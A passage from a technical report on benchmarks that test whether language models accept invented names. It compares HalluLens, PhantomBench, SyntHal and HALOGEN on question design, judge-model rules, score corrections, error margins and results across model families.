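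Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two kinds of question produced almost identical results. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the questions did not use the same invented things in both positions. The 24.8% combines 70% for questions about measurements and the mechanics of tooth movement, 7% for materials and appliances, and 0% for cases and landmark studies. With more questions about measurements and fewer about landmark studies, the average for embedded details could have been far higher than 29.0%.

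These figures also count only clinically consequential errors, so they are not false acceptance rates. An answer that confidently described a nonexistent bracket would not count for that reason alone, because Allaf and Ozcan put invented appliances in a separate class of errors that waste a clinician's time or money. A model could therefore accept every invented study in the test and still score zero on this measure. Separating harmful answers from merely false ones is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed the invented detail.

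A better comparison would use each invented name in two prompts. The tester could first ask "What is Trixide-H Tablet used for?", which names an invented medicine from HalluLens. A second prompt, in a new conversation, could describe a patient who takes metformin, lisinopril and Trixide-H Tablet and ask whether it is safe to add ibuprofen. A third could leave out the invented medicine to show how the model answers the clinical question without it.

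The longer prompt also needs an extra scoring category. A model could correctly warn that ibuprofen and lisinopril together can harm the kidneys without mentioning Trixide-H. It would have invented nothing, but the user would still not know that one of the three medicines is unidentified. The tester should record this as an answer that ignored the name, separate from abstentions and hallucinations.

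### A practical spread of questions

No single question covers all of this, but five kinds would cover most of it. For an invented company they might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a company called Dalete Systems? | Whether the model doubts the name when asked directly |
| Open request | What can you tell me about the company Dalete Systems? | How it responds to an ordinary request for information |
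| Specific fact with few likely answers | Which country is Dalete Systems based in? | Whether it resists an easy guess |
| Specific fact with many possible answers | Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | Whether it makes up a detail with no obvious default |
| Detail in a longer prompt | We are choosing between SAP, Oracle and Dalete Systems for our payroll. Which would suit a small charity? | Whether it notices the name while doing something else |

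Each question needs its own conversation, because asking first whether the company exists would hint that it may not. The tester should use all five kinds of question with every name, in at least two wordings, and keep the system prompt the same throughout. With 200 names and two wordings, this comes to 2,000 prompts, which is a small test by current standards. The tester should also ask the same questions about real companies, including small ones, for comparison.

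Evaluators should report the results for each kind of question separately, because a combined score depends on how many questions of each kind are asked. On PhantomBench's invented terms, an equal mixture of the four basic questions gives Llama 3.1 8B a hallucination rate of 11.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0%. If 70% of the questions were about existence and 10% were of each other kind, the order would reverse, with Llama at 13.1% and Gemini at 7.3%, even though the names and the models' answers stayed the same.

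## Judging the answers and calculating the scores

A reply that gives a founding date for the Octave of Florian is easy to label, unless it also expresses doubt that the holiday exists. Different tests would label that kind of reply differently because they give their judge models different questions.

### What the judge has to decide

| Test | Judge model | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
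| HalluLens | Llama 3.1 70B | The answer shows that the model believes the entity exists |
| PhantomBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The answer does not abstain |
| SyntHal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The answer gives a specific value for the requested fact |
| HALOGEN (meetings) | Llama-2 70B | The answer confirms that the meeting took place |

Bang and colleagues show their judge several labelled examples. In one, the reply offers "some general information" about Trixide-H Tablet and advises the user to see a doctor, but gives no facts about the medicine. They count this as belief. Lu and colleagues would count it as a refusal because it contains no value, but they are stricter about guesses. In SyntHal, they count "I am not sure, but his name might be John" as a hallucination. They also count off-topic answers as refusals, so a model that misunderstands the questions could get a good score.

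Jung and Gonen count many kinds of reply as abstention, including expressions of doubt, objections to the question, requests for context and answers to a corrected question. An answer fails if it gives information about the term as if it existed, "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty". The judge has to decide how much doubt is sufficient. The judge's prompt also includes the statement that the term does not exist. This would mislead a judge grading answers about real names, so a tester should remove it for those answers.

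In their main text, Ravichander and colleagues count an answer as an error if it confirms the meeting or fails to abstain, but in their appendix it must do both. An answer that recounts the lives of Nietzsche and Watt without mentioning a meeting would be an error only under the main text's version. The only question in the prompt they print is whether the text confirms the meeting, which fits the appendix better.

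### One hedged reply under all four rules

Bang and colleagues quote a Claude model's reply about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, an invented plant. The reply describes the plant as a flowering species native to Mexico and adds, "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide". They present this as a sign of caution, but the hedge is only about how much more information the model can provide. Nothing in the reply suggests that the plant might not exist.

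The table applies the four rules to this reply and to a more doubtful one. It changes HALOGEN's question from whether a meeting took place to whether the plant exists. The labels come from reading the rules, and the judge models might label some cases differently.

| Question | Reply | HalluLens | PhantomBench | SyntHal | HALOGEN, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it grow? | The Claude reply | Error | Error | Error | Error |
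| Who first described it? | The Claude reply | Error | Unclear | No error | Error |
| Where does it grow? | "I'm not sure this species exists, but it may be native to Mexico." | No error | Probably no error | Error | No error |

When the question is who first described the plant, SyntHal's rule counts the Claude reply as a refusal because it doesn't give the requested fact. PhantomBench's rules conflict on this reply. The judge's prompt treats it as an error because it gives information about the plant as if it were real, but Jung and Gonen's finer classification counts a reply as an abstention if it assumes the thing exists without giving the requested fact.

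The doubtful reply guesses a country, which counts as an error in SyntHal but would probably pass the other three tests. A model that often guesses while admitting doubt would therefore have a higher error rate under SyntHal's rule than under HalluLens's for the same answers. A tester can avoid choosing between the rules by asking the judge separately whether the reply treats the entity as real and whether it gives the requested fact, then reporting both results.

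### How well the judges agree with people

Bang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 440 answers from 11 models and found 94.77% agreement, with 23 disagreements. They describe this check in their appendix on brainstormed names, so it may not cover invented species, where they noticed Claude's hedged replies.

Lu and colleagues found no disagreements in 200 random answers, which puts the true disagreement rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Their models had to answer with a short phrase, so the judge had little to interpret. For real entities, where the judge also had to decide whether the answer was correct, agreement was 83.3% on 120 answers (κ = 0.750). That sample deliberately included questions with ambiguous or changing answers, which also made judging harder.

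For HALOGEN's impossible meetings, agreement was 83% on 100 answers, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Most of the disagreements must involve either models other than GPT-4 or confirmations that the judge missed. If the judge had misread 17% of GPT-4's denials as confirmations, GPT-4's reported rate would have been about 17%, but it rounds to 0%.

Jung and Gonen had four people, one of them an author, label 120 answers. They used the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the other three about as well as that person does. The judge passed against all four. The test allows the judge to do slightly worse than a person because it costs less, but the judge seems not to have needed this allowance. Its labels had an estimated 0.98 probability of matching the others' at least as well as the left-out person's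 did. This is good evidence that the judge can replace one annotator, but it doesn't show how often the judge is too strict or too lenient, which a tester needs to know to correct a score.

### The judge's instructions can matter more than the judge

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge model's labels depend on its instructions. Three small models gave a total of 900 answers to ordinary questions, and one person labelled each answer for factual errors. Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under several prompts.

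One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the short reference answer did not support. Under this rule, a correct answer with a true extra detail counts as a hallucination. Another prompt told the judge to accept correct details missing from the reference answer and to look for false details.

The table shows each judge's *sensitivity*, the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of sound answers it passes. Both rates combine the error counts for the three models that wrote the answers.

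| Judge | Instruction | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Flag unsupported claims | 99.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Flag false claims | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flag unsupported claims | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flag false claims | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Flag unsupported claims | 73.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Flag false claims | 35.2% | 94.8% |

Under the stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged more than three quarters of the sound answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same instruction but judged answers almost as if it had been told to look for false claims. The prompts also differed in length and structure, so Valjakka and colleagues tested which difference mattered in a separate experiment with GPT-5 mini. Changing the definition of a hallucination improved agreement with the human labels, but adding more detailed steps did not.

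These were ordinary questions, and labelling the answers often required factual knowledge that a judge does not need for *Penapis lusitanica*. But phrases such as "sufficient caveats" are also open to interpretation, and two capable judges might disagree about them as much as GPT-5.4 and Claude did here. A figure such as 94.77% therefore applies only to one judge with one prompt, and a tester who changes either should repeat the check.

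Longer answers were also harder to label. With the better instruction, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. This is consistent with the perfect agreement on SyntHal's short phrases, and suggests that people need to check a larger sample of answers to open requests. Some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous answers, because two people who labelled 300 answers agreed on only 90.3% of them.

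### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If a tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple arithmetic can correct the score. Let *f* be the true false acceptance rate and *p* the rate that the judge reports. The judge flags some of the real errors and, by mistake, some of the sound answers:

*p* = sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

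In HalluLens, the judge marked Llama 3.1 405B as accepting 11.5% of the mixed names. Bang and colleagues give only the judge's overall agreement, about 95%, and not its sensitivity or specificity. If both are 95%, the corrected rate is (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.90, or 7.2%. The judge would flag about 115 of every 1,000 answers, about 46 of them wrongly.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity, because most of this model's answers are sound. If a tester estimates a specificity of 95% from 200 sound answers, the margin of error is about three points. The corrected rate would be 4.0% at a specificity of 92% and 10.2% at 98%.

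The same assumption gives an impossible result for the brainstormed names. The judge's reported rate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.28%, which the formula converts to −3.0%. The judge must have passed about 98% or more of the model's sound answers about these names, so the assumed specificity of 95% is too low. Error rates measured on one kind of name, or on one model's style of answer, may not apply to another, so a tester should estimate them separately. For a model with few acceptances, it is simpler to have people read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

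A judge's mistakes also make models look more alike. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95% for every model, the reported difference between any two models is 90% of the true difference. Equal error rates like these don't change the models' ranking, but the ranking can change if the judge is less accurate on one model's style than on another's.

### Formulas for the scores

The two basic scores are:

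false acceptance rate = questions about invented entities answered as if the entity existed / all questions about invented entities

false refusal rate = questions about real entities on which the model abstains / all questions about real entities

Bang and colleagues define the false acceptance rate this way when they introduce it, but later mistakenly describe it as the share of cases in which the model does *not* believe that the entity exists. Taken literally, the later description would mean that Llama 3.1 405B, which they present as the best model on the test, accepted 88.5% of the mixed names.

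The "hallucination rates" in PhantomBench and SyntHal are also false acceptance rates, though each benchmark judges answers by its own rule. In PhantomBench, the rates for reasoning models leave out answers that the model did not finish. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B finished only 24.5% of its answers to place questions about invented terms, and 43.9% of those were hallucinations. That is 10.8% of all these questions, but the share would have been 86.2% if every unfinished answer had ended in a hallucination. Evaluators should report the share of unfinished answers next to the score.

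Ravichander and colleagues use a set of scores that covers both tasks a model should refuse and tasks it should answer:

response ratio = prompts the model answers / all prompts

utility, when it should refuse = 1 − response ratio

utility, when it should answer = average over all prompts of the share of claims that are correct, counting a refusal as 0

GPT-3.5 answered 4% of the prompts about impossible meetings, so its utility on that task was 0.96. Llama-2 70B answered 65% of the prompts for biographies of real people, and an average of 34% of the claims in its answers were false. Its utility on that task was therefore 0.65 × 0.66 = 0.43.

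On tasks that a model should answer, a refusal and an entirely false biography both have a utility of zero. Scoring them equally is hard to defend for rare real people, because only the false biography can mislead the user. Bang and colleagues avoid the problem for short questions about real topics by reporting three numbers: the false refusal rate, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, and the share of all questions answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 405B, these were 56.8%, 26.8% and 31.6%.

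### Why invented names need real ones beside them

Suppose model A abstains on 95% of invented names and 60% of real ones, while model B abstains on 85% of invented names and 5% of real ones. Model A does better on the invented names alone, with a false acceptance rate of 5% against 15%, but it refuses most questions about things that exist.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of invented names on which a model abstains and the share of real names about which it answers. Model A gets (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5%, and model B gets (85 + 95) / 2 = 90%. A program that always abstains or never abstains gets 50%.

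The average treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a tester may consider one worse. If a false acceptance does *k* times as much harm as a false refusal, the total harm on 100 invented and 100 real names is 5*k* + 60 for A and 15*k* + 5 for B. Model A is the better choice if *k* is above 5.5, a value that could be reasonable for questions about medicines.

The choice of real questions also affects the combined score. HalluLens contains short questions about real topics and requests for longer answers. The table combines the results from each set with the average false acceptance rate on invented names.

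| Model | False acceptance | False refusal, short | False refusal, long | Balanced accuracy, short | Balanced accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 8.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 22.7% | 51.9% | 82.1% |

GPT-4o does better than Llama 3.1 405B on the short questions and worse on the requests for long answers. Neither set can be compared fairly with the invented names. The short questions require precise facts, so a model may recognize the topic and still be unable to answer. The requests for long answers exclude the more obscure topics. A proper comparison would put real and invented names of the same kind into the same templates.

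The judge should also apply the same rule to denials about real and invented names. For the short questions, Bang and colleagues tell the judge not to count correcting the user as abstaining, because those questions contain no false assumptions. In one of their examples, a chatbot wrongly denies that the cyclist Anna van der Breggen joined an important team in 2014. They count this as an attempted answer, so it doesn't raise the false refusal rate. But a model that denied an invented name in the same way would pass. A model that denies everything could therefore look selective, with few false acceptances and few false refusals.

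Balanced accuracy also ignores whether the answers about real things are correct. GPT-4o attempted almost 96% of the short questions but answered only 52.6% of them correctly, so evaluators should report both figures.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented names and on common real names. Most models abstained much more often on the invented names. But the three that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the common real names. Jung and Gonen suggest that a general tendency to abstain explains part of these models' good scores.

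Some abstentions on common names may be correct, though. Jung and Gonen found that models often declined to answer a question about a common concept because the question did not apply, for instance when the concept had no particular date or place. A false refusal rate should therefore count only questions that have an answer.

### What an abstention can contain

Jung and Gonen also had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort each abstention into whichever of five kinds fitted it best. The table illustrates the kinds with made-up replies to the question of when the Octave of Florian began.

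| Kind | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | I have no information about a holiday with that name. |
| Alternative | You may mean the feast of Saint Florian, which is on 4 May. |
| Context | Where did you come across this name? |
| Decomposition | An octave is an eight-day church celebration, so this may be one in honour of Saint Florian. |
| Presumption | The Octave of Florian has no single founding date. |

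All five count as successes. The alternative is the most useful reply if the user confused two names, but it can introduce new errors.

To find out how common such errors are, Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers from different models. They found specific claims about related things in 23 and checked those claims on the web. Eleven answers, or 17.2% of the 64, contained claims that were false or about things that don't exist. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

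When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave an exact date. One of the examples in the HalluLens judge's prompt may have the same problem. In it, the chatbot finds nothing about the invented species *Pseudopagurodes crinita*, but adds that the genus consists of hermit crabs in the family Diogenidae. The genus is real but appears to belong to the family Paguridae. The example's label is still correct because the chatbot did not treat the species as real.

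A label of "accepted" or "abstained" hides false claims in answers that abstain, and these could outnumber the errors it shows. If a model accepts 10% of invented names and 17.2% of its abstentions contain a false claim, another 15.5% of all its answers are partly false. The total is 25.5%, about two and a half times the reported rate. A tester could at least have the judge record whether an abstaining answer makes any other specific claims, and have people check a sample of those. Checking every claim would require most of the work that invented names are meant to avoid.

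### Margins of error when names share parts

Mixed names that share a genus widen the margin of error, because a model that accepts one invented species of *Mycobacterium* will probably accept others. Recurring people in HALOGEN's impossible meetings have the same effect.

Suppose a tester makes 20 names from each of 100 genera, or 2,000 in total, and a model accepts 40% of them. The usual 95% margin of error is ±2.1 percentage points. If the results for two names from the same genus have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large, and the margin becomes ±5.6 points. The 2,000 names then give about as much precision as 300 unrelated ones.

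The tester doesn't have to guess the correlation. Valjakka and colleagues had three answers to each question, and kept them together when they calculated a margin of error by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the data many times. For mixed names, the tester can do the same with genera:

1. Draw 100 genera at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all 20 answers for each genus drawn, counting them twice if the genus comes up twice.
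3. Calculate the false acceptance rate.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, the tester should use the same genera for both in every round and calculate the difference between their scores. If people have checked a sample of the judge's labels, the tester can also redraw that sample in each round and apply the correction for judge error, so that the range includes the uncertainty about the judge.

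Names can also share epithets. The tester can then calculate the variance once with the names grouped by genus and once with them grouped by epithet, add the two, and subtract the variance for ungrouped names, because the sum includes it twice. If each epithet also appears in 20 names, with a correlation of 0.1, the margin in this example grows from ±5.6 to ±6.3 points.

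## How models behave without search, on invented and on rare real entities

In closed-book tests, models accept anywhere from 2% to 95% of invented names. Larger and newer models sometimes do much worse than smaller and older ones, and a model that does well on one set of names can do badly on another.

### The 2024 models in HalluLens

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all released in 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful for comparing two kinds of invented name. The table gives each model's false acceptance rate on the mixed names and on the names that language models generated. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

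| Model | Mixed names | Brainstormed names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% |
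| Mistral Nemo | 90.9% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers to the short questions about real topics but accepted about two thirds of the mixed names, so knowing many facts is evidently a different skill from noticing an unfamiliar name.

The newer of the two Llama 70B models accepted far more mixed names than the older one (66.9% against 40.7%) and twice as many brainstormed ones. It also wrongly refused fewer of the short questions about real topics (20% against 52%) and answered more of them correctly (40% against 30%). Meta seems to have made the newer model more willing to answer, which improved its results on real topics but also led it to accept more invented names.

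The models rank similarly but not identically on the two kinds of name. Bang and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.59, which means the two rankings put 62 of the 78 pairs of models in the same order. Claude 3 Haiku moves the most, from eleventh place on mixed names to fourth on brainstormed ones.

### Why models accepted more of the mixed names

Bang and colleagues' figures show that all 13 models accepted fewer of the brainstormed names, although they write in their discussion that the models accepted more.

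The gap could come from the subject matter rather than the mixing, and comparing the mixed names across domains partly tests this. The same program mixed the names in all four domains, so differences between domains must have another cause. The table averages 11 models and excludes the two Gemma models, which refused to discuss any medicine.

| Names | Average false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed, bacteria | 75.5% |
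| Mixed, plants | 69.9% |
| Mixed, animals | 50.1% |
| Mixed, medicines | 34.4% |
| Brainstormed, all | 24.8% |

Acceptance rates for bacteria and medicine names differ by 41 percentage points, more than the 33-point gap between mixed and brainstormed names overall. The rate for mixed medicine names is only about ten points above the rate for brainstormed names, and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted mixed medicine names less often than brainstormed ones. Subject matter could therefore account for much of the gap between mixed and brainstormed names, perhaps because, as Münch and colleagues point out, the standard format for species names makes any new one look right.

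The medicines are an imperfect comparison, however. Other models may share some of Gemma's reluctance to discuss medicines, which would lower their scores whether or not they recognized the names as unfamiliar. Bang and colleagues also did not search the web for the mixed names, so more of those may belong to real things, which would raise the scores slightly.

### Large differences between model families

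Jung and Gonen published PhantomBench in June 2026 with results for 21 models, most of them newer than those in HalluLens. The six models they tested most thoroughly had average hallucination rates on the full set ranging from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The next table covers the smaller subsets, which more models answered, and weights questions about existence, meaning, date and place equally.

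| Model | Invented terms | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.8% | 74.0% |

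Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading commercial models in 2025, hallucinated about six times as often on invented entities as Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from the previous year. Google's Gemma models also got much worse from one generation to the next. Even when asked directly whether invented entities existed, Gemma 3 12B accepted 47.5% of them, compared with 7.2% for Gemma 2 9B. The newer of the two Llama 70B models also accepted more invented names than the older one.

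Four models appear in both tests. The fairest comparison is between HalluLens's open requests and PhantomBench's questions about what an entity is.

| Model | HalluLens, mixed names | HalluLens, brainstormed names | PhantomBench entities, meaning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 47.8% |

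Llama and Gemma score almost the same on PhantomBench's entities as on HalluLens's brainstormed names. This is reassuring because the two teams made their names very differently. Qwen's results are much less consistent. It scored nearly as well as Llama on PhantomBench, but it accepted a third of the brainstormed names in HalluLens and had the highest rate of the four main models in SyntHal, 87.1%, when Lu and colleagues asked for a short phrase.

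The wording may explain some of this. HalluLens often adds context, such as the city where a bookstore is supposed to be, which gives the model details it can use in an answer. PhantomBench puts each name in quotation marks, which may draw attention to an odd phrase. Neither difference explains why Qwen would be more sensitive to such details than Llama, so a low score on a single test is weak evidence that a model is careful in general.

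### Larger models

Larger models do better than smaller ones from the same family on most language tasks, but Jung and Gonen found that this held only up to a point for invented names.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
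| Llama 3 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% |

Qwen 3 models hallucinate steadily less about entities as their size increases up to 14B, but the 32B model hallucinates about as much as the smallest one. On questions about place, the 32B model hallucinated 43.1% of the time, ten percentage points more than the 1.7B model.

The jump in scores between the 14B and 32B Qwen 3 models may come from a change in training method rather than from size. Alibaba trained the models up to 14B largely to imitate larger ones, while the 32B model went through a longer training process of its own. Testing the 32B model at different stages of its training would show when it began to accept more invented names.

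HalluLens includes a much larger Llama model, which also changes how the Llama result can be interpreted. Among its Llama 3.1 models, acceptance of mixed names rose from 19.8% at 8B to 40.7% at 70B, then fell to 11.5% at 405B. The 70B model may therefore be an exception, and the largest Llama may be the least likely to accept mixed names. The gap between versions 3.1 and 3.3 also makes the choice of 70B model important, but Jung and Gonen list theirs only as Llama 3.

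Size has a more consistent effect on questions about real subjects. In the closed-book part of HALLUHARD, Fan and colleagues measured how many of a model's cited claims were unsupported by the source it cited and how many of its programming answers contained invented code. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. A larger model has learned more about real subjects, so it has to guess less often. Learning more doesn't help with an invented name, where a model can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer.

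### Models that reason before answering

Jung and Gonen tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B. Both hallucinated about half the time or more when a question asked about an invented entity as if it were real. They conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, and cite earlier studies that found the same.

Their comparison is weak evidence for this. Gemma 3 12B, which they don't class as a reasoning model, did worse than both, and they didn't compare either model with a version that doesn't reason. DeepSeek made its 32B model by training Qwen 2.5 32B on answers from a much larger reasoning model. If those answers seldom included "I don't know", that could explain the result even if reasoning had no effect. The natural comparison would be the original Qwen 2.5 32B, which they didn't test.

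GPT-OSS 20B had lower hallucination rates at its medium reasoning setting than at its low setting on all eight combinations of question type and dataset, but those rates leave out its many unfinished answers. Counting all of those as hallucinations would reverse the result for seven of the eight combinations. The exception is questions about the meaning of invented terms, where the rate would be at most 52.5% at the medium setting, against 54.7% at the low setting.

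Fan and colleagues compared two model families with thinking on and off, a comparison PhantomBench lacks. They asked 350 short questions about invented or very obscure things. With thinking on, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, abstained significantly more often, especially when the subject was obscure but real, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often. In HALLUHARD's longer conversations, thinking lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's was about the same in both modes (75.8% and 76.8%).

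Fan and colleagues suggest that "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. Testing this idea requires a measure of reasoning quality separate from how often the model abstains, or the explanation is circular. A more modest conclusion is that reasoning can help a model either reject a name or construct a convincing answer, and that training probably determines which happens more often.

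### Medical and legal models

Jung and Gonen used 1,102 invented medical terms and 725 invented legal ones to compare three specialized models with the general models they were built from or most closely resemble.

| Subject | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B v0.1: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B v0.1: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

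MedGemma hallucinated much less than Gemma 3 4B, its general counterpart, but still did so on almost half of the questions. Gemma's high rate had left a lot of room for improvement. The other two specialized models, both based on Mistral, did worse than their general counterparts. Three pairs are too few to tell whether specialization usually helps, but they show that it can make a model worse in its own field.

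Specialized knowledge may make it easier for a model to explain some invented terms as if they were real. One of the invented diseases, "myelopathy carcinomas", joins a word for spinal cord disease to a word for a type of cancer, and a model that knows both words has more to draw on for an answer. Without real terms for comparison, the results also don't show whether MedGemma recognizes the invented diseases as unfamiliar or refuses more often in general.

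### Do invented names predict behavior on rare real ones?

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented names can stand in for rare real ones. They used eight models and four types of question, with both terms and entities, for a total of 64 combinations. For each combination, they calculated how often the model abstained on invented names and on rare real names.

Abstention rates on invented and rare names had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common names. Most models also showed similar types of abstention on invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can serve as a proxy for rare ones.

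Fan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Models tended to abstain on questions about invented artworks and research papers and to give wrong answers about real but obscure ones. These questions were part of a set of 350. Half of the works were invented, and the study used the same question templates for both kinds. One question was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, who does not exist.

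These findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on whether two rates are equal. Suppose three models had the following results:

| Model | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on rare real names |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

Each model abstains two thirds as often on rare names as on invented ones, so the correlation between the two rates is exactly 1. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstain less on rare names. Testing only with invented names would rank these three models correctly but overstate how often each abstains on rare ones.

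The underestimate can be large. Model A accepts 10% of invented names but answers 40% of the questions about rare ones. If a quarter of those answers are correct, it gives wrong answers to 30% of the questions, three times its rate on invented names. If all are correct, it makes no mistakes on rare names. PhantomBench's correlation can't distinguish these cases because it concerns how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong.

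The two teams also chose different kinds of rare entities. Jung and Gonen's rare names have at most 15 matches in Dolma, so they may be nearly as unfamiliar to a model as invented names. Fan and colleagues chose papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries. The title of a paper with 40 citations appears in 40 reference lists and probably on many web pages, which may be enough to make the title familiar to a model without teaching it much about the paper.

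Both results have weaknesses. The 64 combinations in PhantomBench come from only eight models, so they are not independent, and the correlation is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Part of the correlation may exist because some models abstain more than others on everything. The lower correlation with common names suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but if most models rarely abstain on common names, that correlation could be lower because their abstention rates vary little.

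HALLUHARD's comparison has 50 questions in each group, so a rate for one model has a margin of error of up to 14 points. Some of its questions would also be hard to answer about any paper, such as one that asks for the DOI, a long identification code, of a paper with six citations on COVID-19 plasma donors. Asking the same questions about well-known papers and artworks would show how much of the difficulty comes from obscurity.

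The practical approach is to compare models on a large set of invented names and to use a smaller set of rare real names, with checked answers, to estimate how often each model misleads people about rare subjects.

### Names that are only partly familiar

Fan and colleagues think obscure real entities are harder for models than invented ones because the training data contains some traces of the real entities but no consistent trace of the invented ones. A model trained on a few mentions of a name may have some chance of guessing correctly, and training can reward it for guessing.

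In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues compared three groups of places. Models most often accepted invented businesses and events in places whose names are moderately common in books. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the paper's explanation and a later chart both indicate that acceptance was highest for these places.

Bang and colleagues suggest that models either know too little about a rare place to invent anything or know enough about a common one to recognize that the business doesn't exist. The second explanation is hard to believe for small businesses, because a model may know a great deal about Paris without knowing all its cafés, so it has no good basis for ruling one out. Also, only the familiarity of the place varies, since every business name is new. The result is consistent with Fan and colleagues' explanation but doesn't test it directly.

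HalluLens's short questions cover real Wikipedia topics, which Bang and colleagues divided into ten levels of prominence. Llama and Claude models refused more often on obscure topics, while GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo seldom refused at any level. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet answered, they were wrong more often on obscure topics. When Llama 3.1 405B answered, it was wrong about equally often at every level. This suggests that its extra refusals on obscure topics were mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly, although it refused too many questions overall.

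### How often models abstain on real entities

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about real entities drawn at random from Wikidata. Each question asks for a short overview of the entity and three facts about it, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first looks for abstentions, then compares the overview with a description of the entity. It checks the three facts only if the overview seems to describe the right entity.

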